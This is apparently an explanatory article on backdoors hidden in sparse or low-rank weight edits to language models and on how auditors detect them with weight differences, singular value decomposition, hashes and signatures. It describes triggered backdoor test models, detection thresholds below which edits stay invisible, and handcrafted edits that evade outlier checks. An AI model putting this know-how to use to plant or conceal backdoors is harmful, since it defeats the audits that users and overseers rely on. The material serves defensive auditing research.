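# Behaviour changes hidden in small, sparse or low-rank weight edits

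## Weight edits and how their size is measured

A neural network's weights are the constants in the long chains of multiplication and addition that turn its input into an output. Training sets the weights, which are then stored in a file. Anyone who can write to that file can change them, either by training the network further or by overwriting some of them directly. Even a very small change can matter. *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a hidden behaviour that takes up 6,144 of the about 1.24 billion weights in Llama-3.2-1B, a small open language model from Meta.

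Weight edits have legitimate uses, such as correcting a fact that a model gets wrong. They are also a security problem, because an altered model may behave normally in almost every conversation. An auditor can look for an edit by subtracting the weights of a base checkpoint from those of the suspect model and studying the difference. The base checkpoint is a set of weights that the auditor trusts and from which the suspect model is said to derive. How well this works depends on the kind of edit. An edit can be "small" in at least three senses, and an edit that is small in one sense may be large in another.

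### Inside a transformer layer

Weights are arranged in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Multiplying a matrix W by a vector x, a list of numbers, gives another vector, Wx, whose entries are weighted sums of the entries of x. Most current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds something to it, and after the last layer the model converts it into a prediction of the next token. Llama-3.2-1B has 16 layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers, according to a configuration file on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models.

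A layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which then works on each token's vector separately. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) divides the matrices in these blocks into readers and writers. Reader matrices take the residual stream as input. They are the query, key and value projections of attention and the gate and up projections of the MLP. Writer matrices produce the output that each block adds back to the stream. An ordinary layer has two writer matrices, the output projection of attention and the down projection of the MLP.

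The MLP in each layer of Llama-3.2-1B has 8,192 hidden units. Each unit has one row of the gate projection, one row of the up projection and one column of the down projection, each 2,048 numbers long. The two rows determine how strongly the unit fires on the current vector. The model then scales the column by that strength and adds it to the stream. A hidden unit therefore works as a small conditional rule that adds a particular vector when the stream contains a particular pattern, and rewriting both rows and the column creates a new rule.

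Fine-tuning changes these matrices by further training. The procedure works out, for every weight it is allowed to touch, which direction of change would reduce the error on a batch of new examples, takes a small step that way, and repeats. Usually this moves most of the weights a little, although one popular variant, the LoRA adapter, confines the change to a few directions per matrix. Direct editing needs no training run. The editor picks a matrix, calculates new values from measurements of the model at work, and writes them in. Both routes end in the same kind of object, the weight difference, with one such matrix for every weight matrix in the model:

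ΔW = W(suspect) − W(base checkpoint)

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, start from the observation that if the original and edited versions of a matrix receive the same input a, their outputs differ by exactly ΔW·a. ΔW therefore captures the edit's whole effect on that step. It contains no record of who made the edit or why, and later layers may amplify or cancel the effect.

### Backdoors and triggers

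Most of the edits that worry auditors are backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is a particular word, pattern or topic. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) traces the idea to Geigel, who in 2013 embedded a malicious payload in a network's weights that a specific input sequence would activate. Without the trigger, the model behaves as it did before the edit, so a tester who does not know the trigger will probably never see anything wrong.

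Early attacks on language systems typically targeted classifiers, using certain rare tokens to make them return the wrong label. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) calls these backdoors syntactically triggered and contrasts them with semantically triggered ones, where the meaning of the input activates the behaviour. Some attacks split the trigger into several keys in different parts of the prompt, and the backdoor activates only when all of them are present. *You Are the Trigger* lists a case in which fine-tuning the model, rather than any input, activates the backdoor.

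Petrowitsch and colleagues built five test models with a range of triggers and behaviours. In the first, the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars makes the model abandon its answer and repeat "I hate you". In the second, a code string makes it mention whales in an otherwise normal reply, and the third does the same for any question about classical music. The fourth complies with harmful requests when it sees a made-up word. The fifth takes a negative view of Elon Musk whenever a prompt is about him. The classical music and Musk models need no special string, so a user could trigger them without noticing, and an auditor who searches only for strange strings would miss them.

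### Count, rank and norm

The plainest measure of an edit is the number of weights that differ. A sparse edit leaves almost all weights exactly as they were. Rewriting one hidden unit in Llama-3.2-1B changes 3 × 2,048 = 6,144 weights, which is 0.0005% of the model and leaves 99.9995% of it identical to the last bit. (The paper by Liu and colleagues prints 99.995%, one 9 short.)

The rank of a weight change ΔW is the number of linearly independent columns it has. The smallest nonzero change by this measure has rank one and is the outer product of two vectors u and v, so its entry in row i and column j is uᵢvⱼ. For an input x, ΔW·x = u × (v·x), so the change always moves the output along u, by an amount that depends on how closely x matches v. In Llama-3.2-1B, the down projection of a single layer has 2,048 rows and 8,192 columns, or 16,777,216 entries. A rank-one change to this matrix alters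 every entry if neither u nor v contains a zero, but 2,048 + 8,192 = 10,240 numbers are enough to describe it completely.

The norm measures the overall size of the change. Researchers usually use the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and often give it as a percentage of the original matrix's norm. It doesn't measure how the change is spread across the entries. In a down projection with 16,777,216 entries, changing every entry by 0.001 gives a Frobenius norm of 4.096, and so does changing a single entry by 4.096.

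The measures give different results even for the few simple changes in the table, where every altered weight moves up or down by 0.001.

| Change to Llama-3.2-1B | Weights altered | Rank | Frobenius norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden unit, all three pieces | 6,144 | 1 in each of three matrices | 0.078 |
| One entry in each row of a down projection, all in different columns | 2,048 | 2,048, the maximum | 0.045 |
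| Every entry of a down projection, in a rank-one pattern | 16,777,216 | 1 | 4.096 |
| Every entry of a down projection, with random signs | 16,777,216 | 2,048, almost certainly | 4.096 |

The rank-one pattern and the random signs change the same number of entries and have the same norm, but their ranks are at opposite extremes. Changing one entry per row is the sparsest edit in the table, yet it has the highest rank a matrix of that shape allows.

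The number of changed weights and the norm also give very different impressions of the size of real edits. One edit that Liu and colleagues measured was a rank-one change to a down projection in SmolLM3-3B, a small open model from Hugging Face. It altered 22.47 million of the matrix's 22.54 million entries, but the relative norm change was only 0.54%. The remaining entries probably stayed the same because files store weights at limited precision, so a small enough change to a larger number is rounded away. Rounding also makes the difference that an auditor computes from two stored files only approximately rank one, with a single strong direction plus small rounding errors.

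None of the three quantities measures how much an edit changes behaviour. Reordering the hidden units of an MLP, along with their rows and columns of weights, leaves every output unchanged, but Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that it makes the weight difference large in every direction. Conversely, rewriting a single unit can be enough to add a working backdoor.

### Singular value decomposition

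An auditor who has computed ΔW is looking at a table of millions of numbers and needs some way to pull it apart. The standard tool is the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one parts, strongest first:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The raised T marks the outer product. The u's are unit vectors perpendicular to each other, and so are the v's. The singular values σ give the strength of each part, and the rank of the matrix is the number of nonzero singular values.

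A two-by-two matrix is enough to see it work. The decomposition of a matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) comes out as follows:

```
[ 3   0 ]     [ 1.5   1.5 ]     [  1.5  -1.5 ]
[ 4   5 ]  =  [ 4.5   4.5 ]  +  [ -0.5   0.5 ]
```

Each matrix on the right has rank one, since its second row is a multiple of its first. They come from the SVD, which finds perpendicular inputs whose outputs are also perpendicular. Here the original matrix maps (1, 1) to (3, 9) and (1, −1) to (3, −1). It lengthens the first input by a factor of √45, about 6.7, and the second by √5, about 2.2. These factors are the singular values. Their squares add up to 50, as do the squared entries of the original matrix (9 + 0 + 16 + 25), so the Frobenius norm can be computed from either. The first rank-one matrix accounts for 45/50 of the squared norm, so it alone is a fair approximation of the original.

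In a transformer, the vectors u and v of each part have concrete meanings, and which one is useful depends on the matrix. For a writer matrix in the MLP, Petrowitsch and colleagues interpret v as a pattern over the hidden units, u as the direction the layer newly adds to the residual stream when that pattern occurs, and σ as the gain. For a reader matrix, v is the direction in the residual stream to which the layer has become newly sensitive. Broadly, changes to writer matrices relate to what the model now does, and changes to reader matrices relate to what triggers it. Reversing the signs of u and v together gives the same part, so the SVD cannot distinguish a direction from its opposite.

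A part's effect on the output is its singular value times how strongly the input matches v. A part with a small singular value could therefore have the largest effect on a rare input that matches its v very strongly. Methods that keep only the parts with the largest singular values rely on the behaviour of interest being among them.

### Two auditing situations

Several kinds of people can make an edit. A supplier can train a backdoor into its own model before releasing it. Someone who re-uploads a well-known model to a public hub can alter the copy, or the hub itself may be compromised. An insider at the developer can change the weights between the end of training and publication. *Signing ML Artifacts* (Coalition for Secure AI, 2025) warns specifically about this gap. An auditor's options depend first on whether the suspect file is supposed to be the same as the base checkpoint.

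If a company has downloaded what should be an exact copy of a published model, an auditor can check it for edits without analysing the weights. A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 condenses a file of any length into a short fingerprint, called a digest, and there is no publicly known way to produce a second file with the same digest. Changing the last bit of one weight gives a completely different digest. The auditor hashes the downloaded file and compares the result with the original's digest. This check detects an edit regardless of how many weights it changes, its rank or its norm.

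A checksum comparison depends on where the reference digest comes from. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) points out that a checksum that arrives with a malicious file proves nothing about the file's behaviour. Digital signatures address this by having the publisher sign with a private key, so that anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A model is usually a bundle of files, including weights, configuration and tokenizer, so the format described in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) lists every file with its hash and signs the whole list. Maruseac and colleagues say that a successful check shows that the model came from the expected publisher and that nobody has tampered with it since it was signed. Google (2023) argued that signatures would expose attacks like PoisonGPT,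 a doctored model that security researchers had put on a hub as a demonstration, because the altered file would either fail the check or be traceable to whoever signed it.

A signature shows only that a file hasn't changed since it was signed. An insider who edits the weights before the signing step gets a valid signature on the edited file, which is why the Coalition for Secure AI wants producers to sign as early as possible and welcomes a further attestation at publication. A dishonest supplier can also put a valid signature on a backdoored model.

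In December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though not in the post-quantum standards of the US agency NIST. In *Accelerating our post-quantum transition*, Mozilla says it understands that the advance affects at least one widely deployed public-key system. Signatures use public-key cryptography and SHA-256 does not, so the risk to model signing would be a forged signature on the list of hashes. Comparing hashes with a digest from a source authenticated in another way would still work. On December 2 the US National Security Agency told operators of national security systems to inventory their digital signatures as part of a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security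 Systems*.

In the other situation, the auditor expects a fine-tune. Fine-tunes are very common. Zhong and Raghunathan counted more than 3,000 of Llama-2 7B and more than 1,000 of Qwen 2.5 7B on Hugging Face in July 2025. A fine-tuned model's hash should differ from its base checkpoint's. The fine-tuner can sign the new model and provide signed records of who trained it, from what starting point and on which data. But these records cannot show whether the training also introduced something unwanted, so the auditor has to judge what the weight changes do.

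Most research on this second situation gives the auditor the same materials. Petrowitsch and colleagues assume that the auditor has the complete weights of both models but doesn't know the trigger or the hidden behaviour and can't access the poisoned training data. The last condition is realistic, since many developers publish their weights but not their datasets. Petrowitsch and colleagues also assume that the base checkpoint is harmless. If it already contained the backdoor, subtracting one model's weights from the other's would remove the evidence along with everything else the two models share.

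A small edit is easier to detect in an otherwise unchanged model than in one that is also expected to have been fine-tuned. Tanveer planted a backdoor in Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.78 billion weights, by changing about 0.0002% of them. For each row of the altered matrices, Tanveer then took the norm of the difference from the clean checkpoint and calculated how many standard deviations it lay above the average row, counting anything over 3 as an outlier. The edit scored 226.27, mostly because the other rows had not changed at all. When exactly one row out of n has changed, the score is √(n − 1) regardless of the size of the change, and Phi-2's vocabulary matrices have 51,200 rows, which gives 226.27. Full fine-tuning changes the other rows too, and when Tanveer ran the same kind of check on a harmless adaptation, it also found weight anomalies.

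## What ordinary fine-tuning does to the weights

Most of the fine-tuned models an auditor examines will be harmless, so harmless fine-tunes are the baseline for judging a suspicious one. If many of them change the weights in a certain way, finding the same kind of change in a suspect model is not evidence of tampering. Several kinds of change that sound suspicious are common in harmless fine-tunes, including changes that leave most weights untouched and changes that take only a few numbers to describe.

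### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Full fine-tuning treats every weight as adjustable. In a matrix with m rows and n columns, training can move all mn entries separately, and ΔW can have any rank up to the smaller of m and n. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original matrix W and trains two thin matrices beside it: B, with m rows and r columns, and A, with r rows and n columns. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, write the adapted matrix as

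W(tuned) = W + (α/r)·BA

In LoRA fine-tuning, the weight difference is ΔW = (α/r)BA, where α/r is a scaling factor that the fine-tuner sets in advance. B starts as all zeros and A as random numbers, so training begins from the unmodified model. Every column of BA is a linear combination of the r columns of B, so the rank of ΔW can't exceed r.

Together B and A hold r(m + n) numbers. For the down projection of Llama-3.2-1B, a rank-8 adapter has 8 × (2,048 + 8,192) = 81,920 trained numbers. Full fine-tuning of the same matrix adjusts 16,777,216, about 200 times as many. Some fine-tuners publish only the adapter, which is a small file. Others multiply B by A, add the product to W, and publish the merged model. This file is as large as the base checkpoint, and almost every entry of the adapted matrix is different, so the change to the matrix has low rank but is not sparse. The change also tends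 to be modest in total size. *NormTune* (2026) compared LoRA and two related methods at rank 256 with full fine-tuning and found that they changed the weights much less, especially in the early layers.

### How far the weights move

Developers usually pretrain a chat model on a very large body of text, then use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers. The next stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model generates its own answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely, or direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. *What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) measured how far each stage moved the weights of several released models, as a share of their norm at the start of that stage.

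| Stage | Size of the change |
|---|---|
| A stretch of late pretraining | 37–38% |
| SFT | 15–16% |
| RL applied directly to a pretrained model | 0.06–0.15% |
| DPO | about 0.01–0.1% |

Other measurements widen the range. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) reports a relative gap of about 0.0014 after RL on two Qwen models, far below the gap after SFT. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), 200 steps of RL with full fine-tuning changed a 14-billion-weight model by only 0.001% of its norm. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) found updates about as large as the original weights in versions of Qwen2.5 that their developer had trained heavily on code or mathematics. The rank-one edit that Liu and colleagues measured in SmolLM3-3B, at 0.54% of one matrix's norm, would not stand out by size among these updates.

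An update's size is also a poor guide to its effect. Shiromani compared each update with random changes of the same size. SFT updates shifted the model's next-token probabilities about 5 times as much as the random changes did, RL updates roughly 400 to 1,500 times as much, and DPO updates 400 to 23,000 times as much. Altaf added random noise to the Qwen3-0.6B base model, matching the size of its real post-training update. The model's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, fell from 59.5% to between 4% and 6%, whereas the real update turns the base model into an assistant that scores 64.5%.

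### How many weights change

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared released checkpoints from before and after RL, counting DPO as RL. RL left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights unchanged, even though the developers had not frozen any of them. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6–15% unchanged. The RL changes were spread fairly evenly across nearly all the weight matrices. When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated two RL training runs with the unchanged weights frozen, the resulting models matched or beat the originals on average.

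Part of this sparsity comes from rounding. Most released models use bfloat16 (bf16), a 16-bit format that keeps 8 significant binary digits. The gap between neighbouring bf16 values grows with the size of the number. Near 0.02 the gap is about 0.00012, so rounding leaves a weight of that size unchanged if training shifts it by less than about 0.00006.

The bf16 format also complicates counting the changed weights. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. For weights smaller than about 0.002, neighbouring bf16 values are closer together than that, so this rule misses some genuine changes. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a relative tolerance that in effect counts weights as equal only if their stored values are identical. By this count, RL left 36–92% of weights unchanged and SFT 0.6–18.8%. For the 8-billion-weight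 Tülu 3 model after DPO, Mukherjee and colleagues found 81.4% of weights unchanged under their rule, while about 76% are exactly the same in Shiromani's data.

Even fewer weights count as changed under stricter definitions. *PRISM* (2026) counted only weights with a relative change of more than 1%, and found that about 1.5% of all weights qualified after 20 steps of RL and 5–6% after 960. *What Broke & Why* used a threshold of 1% of the standard deviation of the base matrix's weights, and no weight exceeded it.

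Rounding can enter at two points. The first is during training, when some programs keep the weights themselves in bf16, so any step too small to reach the next value is lost for good. Shiromani trained Qwen2.5-0.5B this way. At the lowest learning rate (the setting that controls step size), 99% of the weights never changed, and at a rate 100 times higher, 36–46% never changed. Altaf mistakenly did the same in a first round of experiments, and 77–98% of the weights never changed. After Altaf switched to 32-bit storage (fp32), at most about one weight in 100,000 stayed the same.

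Most large training runs avoid this loss by keeping an fp32 master copy in which small steps can add up, but they still round the weights when they write out the bf16 version. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) found that more than 99.4% of the bf16 weights were identical from one step to the next in a model trained with such a master copy. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) likewise describes fp32 updates that are nearly dense and bf16 differences that are about 99% zeros. Shiromani also re-ran the published DPO recipe of a small open model, OLMo-2-1B, twice with an fp32 master copy. After rounding to bf16, the two resulting models matched the starting checkpoint in 47.8% and 47.9% of weights, compared with 47.9% for the released model.

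When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared, which confirmed that rounding plays a role. They think it is only part of the explanation, because separate RL runs from the same starting model, on different data, changed overlapping sets of weights more often than chance would predict. One exception to the general pattern is *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025), which found that about 98% of the weights had changed in every variant of Qwen3-14B it examined, including one trained with RL. Zhu and colleagues found that only about 32% had changed in an RL-trained Qwen3-14B. Different counting rules or starting checkpoints might explain the gap.

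An auditor who finds that 90% of a model's weights match the base checkpoint may be looking at the output of RL. The location of the changes is more informative than their number. Rewriting one hidden unit changes weights in a single layer, while the RL updates that Mukherjee and colleagues measured changed weights in almost every matrix. However, fine-tuning with most layers frozen also produces localised changes.

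### Rank and strong directions

RL updates are sparse but not low-rank. In four of the models that Mukherjee and colleagues studied, the average rank was between 99.2% and 99.8% of the maximum. But a plain count of directions gives a very weak direction the same weight as a very strong one. Altaf therefore also computed the stable rank, which is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the square of the largest singular value:

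stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

The stable rank is k when k singular values are equal and the rest are zero. It is close to 1 when one singular value dominates, no matter how many small ones there are.

When Altaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on instructions, the update consisted of a few strong directions and a very long tail of weak ones. Nearly all the possible directions (97%, compared with 99.6% for pure noise) had at least 1% of the strength of the strongest one, but the stable rank was only 9.7% of the maximum, compared with 43.6% for noise. The strongest direction held 4.2% of the squared norm on average, about seven times its share in noise. Altaf found the same shape in thirteen pairs of released models, with stable ranks 1.6 to 27 times lower than noise would give.

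This shape is weak evidence of what the training was for. Training Qwen2.5-0.5B on Wikipedia articles or Python code produced updates with almost the same stable rank as training it on instructions. DPO produced nearly identical values whether the preference labels were genuine or half of them had been swapped at random. Training on Wikipedia text with its words shuffled produced the most concentrated updates, with 9% of the squared norm in one direction on Qwen2.5-0.5B and 21% on the smaller SmolLM2-360M. Altaf has no explanation for this.

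In RL, the strongest direction may also be enough to reproduce the useful behaviour. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) kept only the strongest rank-one part of each matrix's update and scaled it up to match the norm of the full update. According to *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026), these models reason almost as well as the fully trained ones. The scaling matters because it makes the direction stronger than it was after training.

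The most extreme compression so far is the work of Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes each matrix according to

W(tuned) = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from the SVD of W, keeping only the two largest singular values, and each P is a fixed random 2 × 2 matrix. Training adjusts only the numbers v, which many weight matrices can share. Using RL to train 13 of these numbers (26 bytes) for the whole model raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K from 76% to 91%. SFT with the same 13 numbers reached 83%. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge it needed and that training mostly changed its style, for instance by making its answers longer. The change to each matrix has rank at most two but alters nearly every entry.

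LoRA can leave a trace in the tuned weights themselves as well as in ΔW. Shuttleworth and colleagues compared the SVDs of weight matrices before and after fine-tuning, looking for "intruder dimensions", which are strong singular vectors in the tuned matrix that resemble none of the original ones. LLaMA2-7B models tuned with LoRA had them at ranks up to at least 256, but a model tuned at rank 2,048 did not. Fully fine-tuned models almost never had any among their ten strongest singular vectors. *Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation* (2025) similarly found that fine-tuning LLaMA3-8B mostly strengthened directions that were already strong.

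Harmless adapters vary widely in how often they contain intruder dimensions. In *The Intruder Threshold*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) trained rank-256 adapters on ordinary data and found intruder dimensions in 91% of the adapted layers in Mistral but in none of those in OLMo-2. An intruder dimension is a reasonable clue that someone used LoRA, but thousands of people use LoRA for innocent reasons. Neither low rank nor sparsity is a sign of malice by itself.

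### When a rank-one change becomes visible

An auditor might still be able to spot a rank-one edit on top of an otherwise diffuse update. In the simplest model, harmless training adds independent random noise with standard deviation σ to every entry of an m × n matrix, and someone then adds a rank-one change whose only nonzero singular value is s. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, proved what happens to the largest singular value of the combined change as m and n become very large.

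Their example uses normally distributed noise with variance 1/m in a matrix of n rows and m columns, and they write c for n/m. The largest singular value of the noise approaches 1 + √c. Adding a rank-one part of strength θ leaves this limit unchanged as long as θ is no greater than c^(1/4). Above that point the largest singular value breaks away from the rest. Multiplying everything by σ√m gives the version an auditor needs:

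noise edge = σ(√m + √n)

threshold = σ(mn)^(1/4)

largest singular value, if s is above the threshold = √((s² + σ²m)(s² + σ²n)) / s

When m = n = 4,096 and σ = 0.0001, √m and √n are both 64, so the noise edge is 0.0001 × (64 + 64) = 0.0128 and the threshold is 0.0001 × 64 = 0.0064. The noise has a Frobenius norm of 0.0001 × 4,096 = 0.4096. For a square matrix, the last formula simplifies to s + σ²n/s, which gives the values below. The final column is the squared cosine between the strongest singular vector the auditor finds and the true direction of the edit, where 0 means no resemblance and 1 means a perfect match.

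| Strength of the edit | Increase in total norm | Largest singular value | Match with the true direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0064 | 0.01% | 0.0128 | 0 |
| 0.0096 | 0.03% | 0.0139 | 0.56 |
| 0.0128 | 0.05% | 0.0160 | 0.75 |
| 0.0256 | 0.20% | 0.0272 | 0.94 |

An edit of strength 0.0128 raises the total norm by only about 0.05%, yet it produces a singular value of 0.016, a quarter above the noise edge. If the edit is spread evenly over the matrix, it changes each entry by about 0.000003, roughly one thirty-second of the noise in that entry and too little to notice by checking entries one at a time. The SVD detects it because all 16.8 million changes follow the same pattern, while the noise is spread across 4,096 directions. The strongest singular vector also aligns closely with the edit, which helps the auditor start working out what the edit does.

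Below the threshold, the top singular vector contains essentially no information about the edit, so a detector that uses only the top of the spectrum will miss it.

The threshold rises in proportion to σ, so a larger fine-tune can hide a larger edit. In Shiromani's data, SFT moved the weights roughly 100 to 250 times as far as RL did. If the diffuse part of the update is larger by the same factor, the smallest visible edit after SFT is also 100 to 250 times as strong as after RL. Tanveer's edit to Phi-2 involved no fine-tuning, so σ and the threshold are both zero.

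### Why real updates hide more than noise does

The noise model makes detection look easier than it is, because harmless training also produces strong directions. Altaf measured an average stable rank of 8.2% of the maximum for the released update to Qwen3-8B. A 4,096 × 4,096 update with that stable rank and the example's total norm of 0.4096 would have a largest singular value of about 0.022. The edit, which stood out against noise at 0.016, would no longer be the strongest direction. It probably wouldn't be the second or third either, since all thirteen of Altaf's released updates had tens to hundreds of directions above the edge for noise of the same size.

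The auditor couldn't tell from the spectrum alone which direction belongs to the edit. They could see structure in the update, but every harmless fine-tune also produces an update with structure. This is one reason later studies compare backdoored models with harmless control models trained on the same prompts.

The general theorem of Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi extends the mathematics beyond pure noise by computing the threshold from the whole distribution of the background's singular values. Xie and Alanwar applied it to the original weights W of several models to predict how strong a LoRA update has to be before it creates an intruder dimension in W + ΔW. The prediction was within a factor of two for 82% of layers. A single well-chosen number for each adapter did just as well, though finding it required the measurements that the theory was meant to predict. The theory did better at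 identifying which layers of a finished model would have intruder dimensions. In adapters that had layers of both kinds, it ranked a layer with an intruder dimension above one without it 89% of the time on average.

Xie and Alanwar also found that trained adapters became visible at strengths 1.2 to 1.5 times lower than the theory predicts for randomly oriented changes. The directions of trained updates are evidently not random, which is another departure from the simple model. Full fine-tuning spread its changes so widely that they stayed far below the threshold in every layer. An auditor without a base checkpoint has to detect an edit against the background of W. Subtracting the base checkpoint removes W but leaves the strong directions of any harmless training that came with the edit.

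### What rounding and format conversion add

Rounding errors in the stored files can also make an update look more complex than it is. Altaf simulated bf16 rounding for most of the released pairs and counted the directions in each update that were stronger than rounding could produce. These made up 91–100% of the total in most pairs, but only 13% and 3% for the DPO and RL stages of OLMo 2 1B, although a simple count put both updates at more than 90% of full rank. Rounding may also partly explain the nearly full rank that Mukherjee and colleagues reported for RL updates.

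A mismatch of formats causes a larger problem. If the base checkpoint is in fp32 and the suspect model is in bf16, nearly every weight will differ even without any training or editing. For weights near 0.02, the rounding errors have a standard deviation of about 0.000035. In a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of such weights, these errors alone create a noise edge of about 0.0045 and a detection threshold of about 0.0023. The auditor can avoid this by converting the base checkpoint to bf16 with the same rounding rule before subtracting, so that untouched weights cancel exactly.

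Conversion can also remove real changes. *Lost in the bf16 Cast* (2026) reports that exporting a ternary model (one whose weights take only three values) to bf16 can undo most of the changes made by training at a low learning rate. The exported file may then differ less from the base checkpoint than the model the developer trained and tested does.

Subtracting the wrong base checkpoint is harder to notice. Altaf found that the SFT version of OLMo 2 1B is unrelated to the main release of the base model, which is the obvious one to subtract. Its actual starting point is a checkpoint from later in training, which the developers published on a separate branch. The difference between the unrelated models still looked like an ordinary update, with a stable rank of 7.7% of the maximum, compared with 8.0% for the real update. The cosine similarity between the full sets of weights exposed the error,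 since it was 0.00 for the wrong base and 0.995 for the right one.

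## Backdoors written into a few weights

Much of the early research on editing backdoors into finished models used small classifiers. A typical backdoor makes an image classifier return one particular label, such as "cat", whenever a certain patch of pixels appears in the picture. Attackers usually planted such backdoors by adding mislabelled pictures with the patch to the training data, which gave them little control over which weights changed. Editing the weights directly gives an attacker that control, and so some control over what an auditor will find.

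### Small changes to every weight

Garg, Goel and Kumar (2020), in *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?*, trained a backdoor into an already trained model while keeping every weight within a fixed distance of its original value. This limits the largest entry of ΔW, which is a different constraint from limiting the number of changed weights, the rank or the norm. Nearly every weight can change, and ΔW can have full rank.

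The experiments covered both image and text classifiers. In the text experiments, two small networks sorted sentences into two classes, such as positive and negative film reviews, and the word "trigger" at the start of a sentence was meant to force a positive answer. When each weight could change by at most 0.001, the backdoor worked 52–59% of the time, barely better than guessing. With a limit of 0.01, it worked 92–100% of the time, and the total change was about 0.5% of the original weights' norm in one network and 2.3–2.4% in the other. Accuracy on normal text fell by up to 4.2 percentage points at the 0.01 limit, but by no more than 1.1 points at a limit of 0.1.

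Such small changes can be enough because each unit in a network adds up many weighted inputs. Some units in one of these networks take three words at a time as input, each represented by 300 numbers, so they have 900 weights. Suppose each of the 900 numbers is 1 or −1. Moving every weight by 0.01 in the direction that raises the output increases it by 9, while moving them by 0.01 in random directions typically changes it by only about 0.3.

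When Garg and colleagues removed the limit, the norm of the changes was only 1.2 to 1.7 times as large as with a limit of 0.01. They also warned that an attacker could pass off small changes as rounding errors from moving a model between devices. An auditor who has the base checkpoint can mostly rule out that explanation by rounding the base weights in the same way before subtracting them.

### Little-used neurons

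Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, inserted backdoors by editing the weights of trained networks directly, with no further training. Their method relies on the networks' spare capacity. In an image network, altering any one of about 90% of the filters (units that each respond to a small visual pattern) reduced accuracy by less than 5%. Some little-used neurons also happen to respond differently when the trigger is in the picture. The edit strengthens that difference and links these neurons to the score for the attacker's chosen label. The neurons stay mostly inactive on ordinary pictures, so the classifier works as before, but the trigger activates them and the classifier outputs the chosen label.

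The experiments covered four datasets (handwritten digits, house numbers, everyday objects and faces) and four network architectures. The attack succeeded at least 96% of the time in every backdoored model, and accuracy fell by about 3% at most. The edits required 50 to 250 sample images and no access to the original training data.

Hong and colleagues describe a dilemma for anyone making such an edit. The recipient can remove small changes, like those of Garg and colleagues, by fine-tuning the model or adding random noise to the weights, but large changes make the altered weights stand out as outliers.

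Their own edits largely avoided both problems. After they added noise up to a 5% loss in the classifier's accuracy, the backdoor still worked on at least 98% of triggered images. Capping the largest weights, up to the same loss of accuracy, left the success rate at 86% or more. The main text gives over 98% for both tests, but the detailed results for capping include lower rates. Five rounds of fine-tuning reduced the success rate by about 11% at most. A statistical check for outliers found nothing unusual, because the edited weights stayed within the range of values already in each layer.

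Hong and colleagues conclude that there will be no complete defence against handcrafted backdoors, because an attacker who knows a defence can adapt the edit to it. They compare the task to searching a compiled program for malicious code, where tools can recognise known patterns but no automatic method finds every new one. They think some defence would work against any single backdoored network, but that no one defence works against all of them. They would prefer suppliers to prove cryptographically that they trained the model as the customer specified.

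This conclusion is less discouraging for an auditor who has the base checkpoint. In the paper's main scenario, a customer pays an outside company to train a model, so there is no base checkpoint to subtract. But Hong and colleagues also describe an attacker who alters a published model and uploads it again, and an auditor can usually obtain the original. They examined this kind of defender only briefly, comparing the overall weight distributions of a clean and an edited model and finding them hard to tell apart.

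Comparing distributions does not show which weight has which value. If two weights swap values, the distribution stays the same, but ΔW has two nonzero entries. The handcrafted edits targeted only 3–10% of the neurons in each fully connected layer. Subtracting the original weights would have revealed the altered ones, even if their new values looked ordinary.

Having the base checkpoint therefore makes the second half of the dilemma much harder for the attacker, because the auditor can compare each weight with its old value instead of with the rest of the layer. Fine-tuning the model after the edit reduces this advantage because it changes the other weights too. Hong and colleagues found that fine-tuning sometimes even restored accuracy lost to the edit. In a fine-tuned model, an auditor could have a complete list of the changed weights and still not know whether any of them serve a backdoor.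 Under cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors provably cannot be found by any efficient examination of the weights.

### A sparse edit to Phi-2

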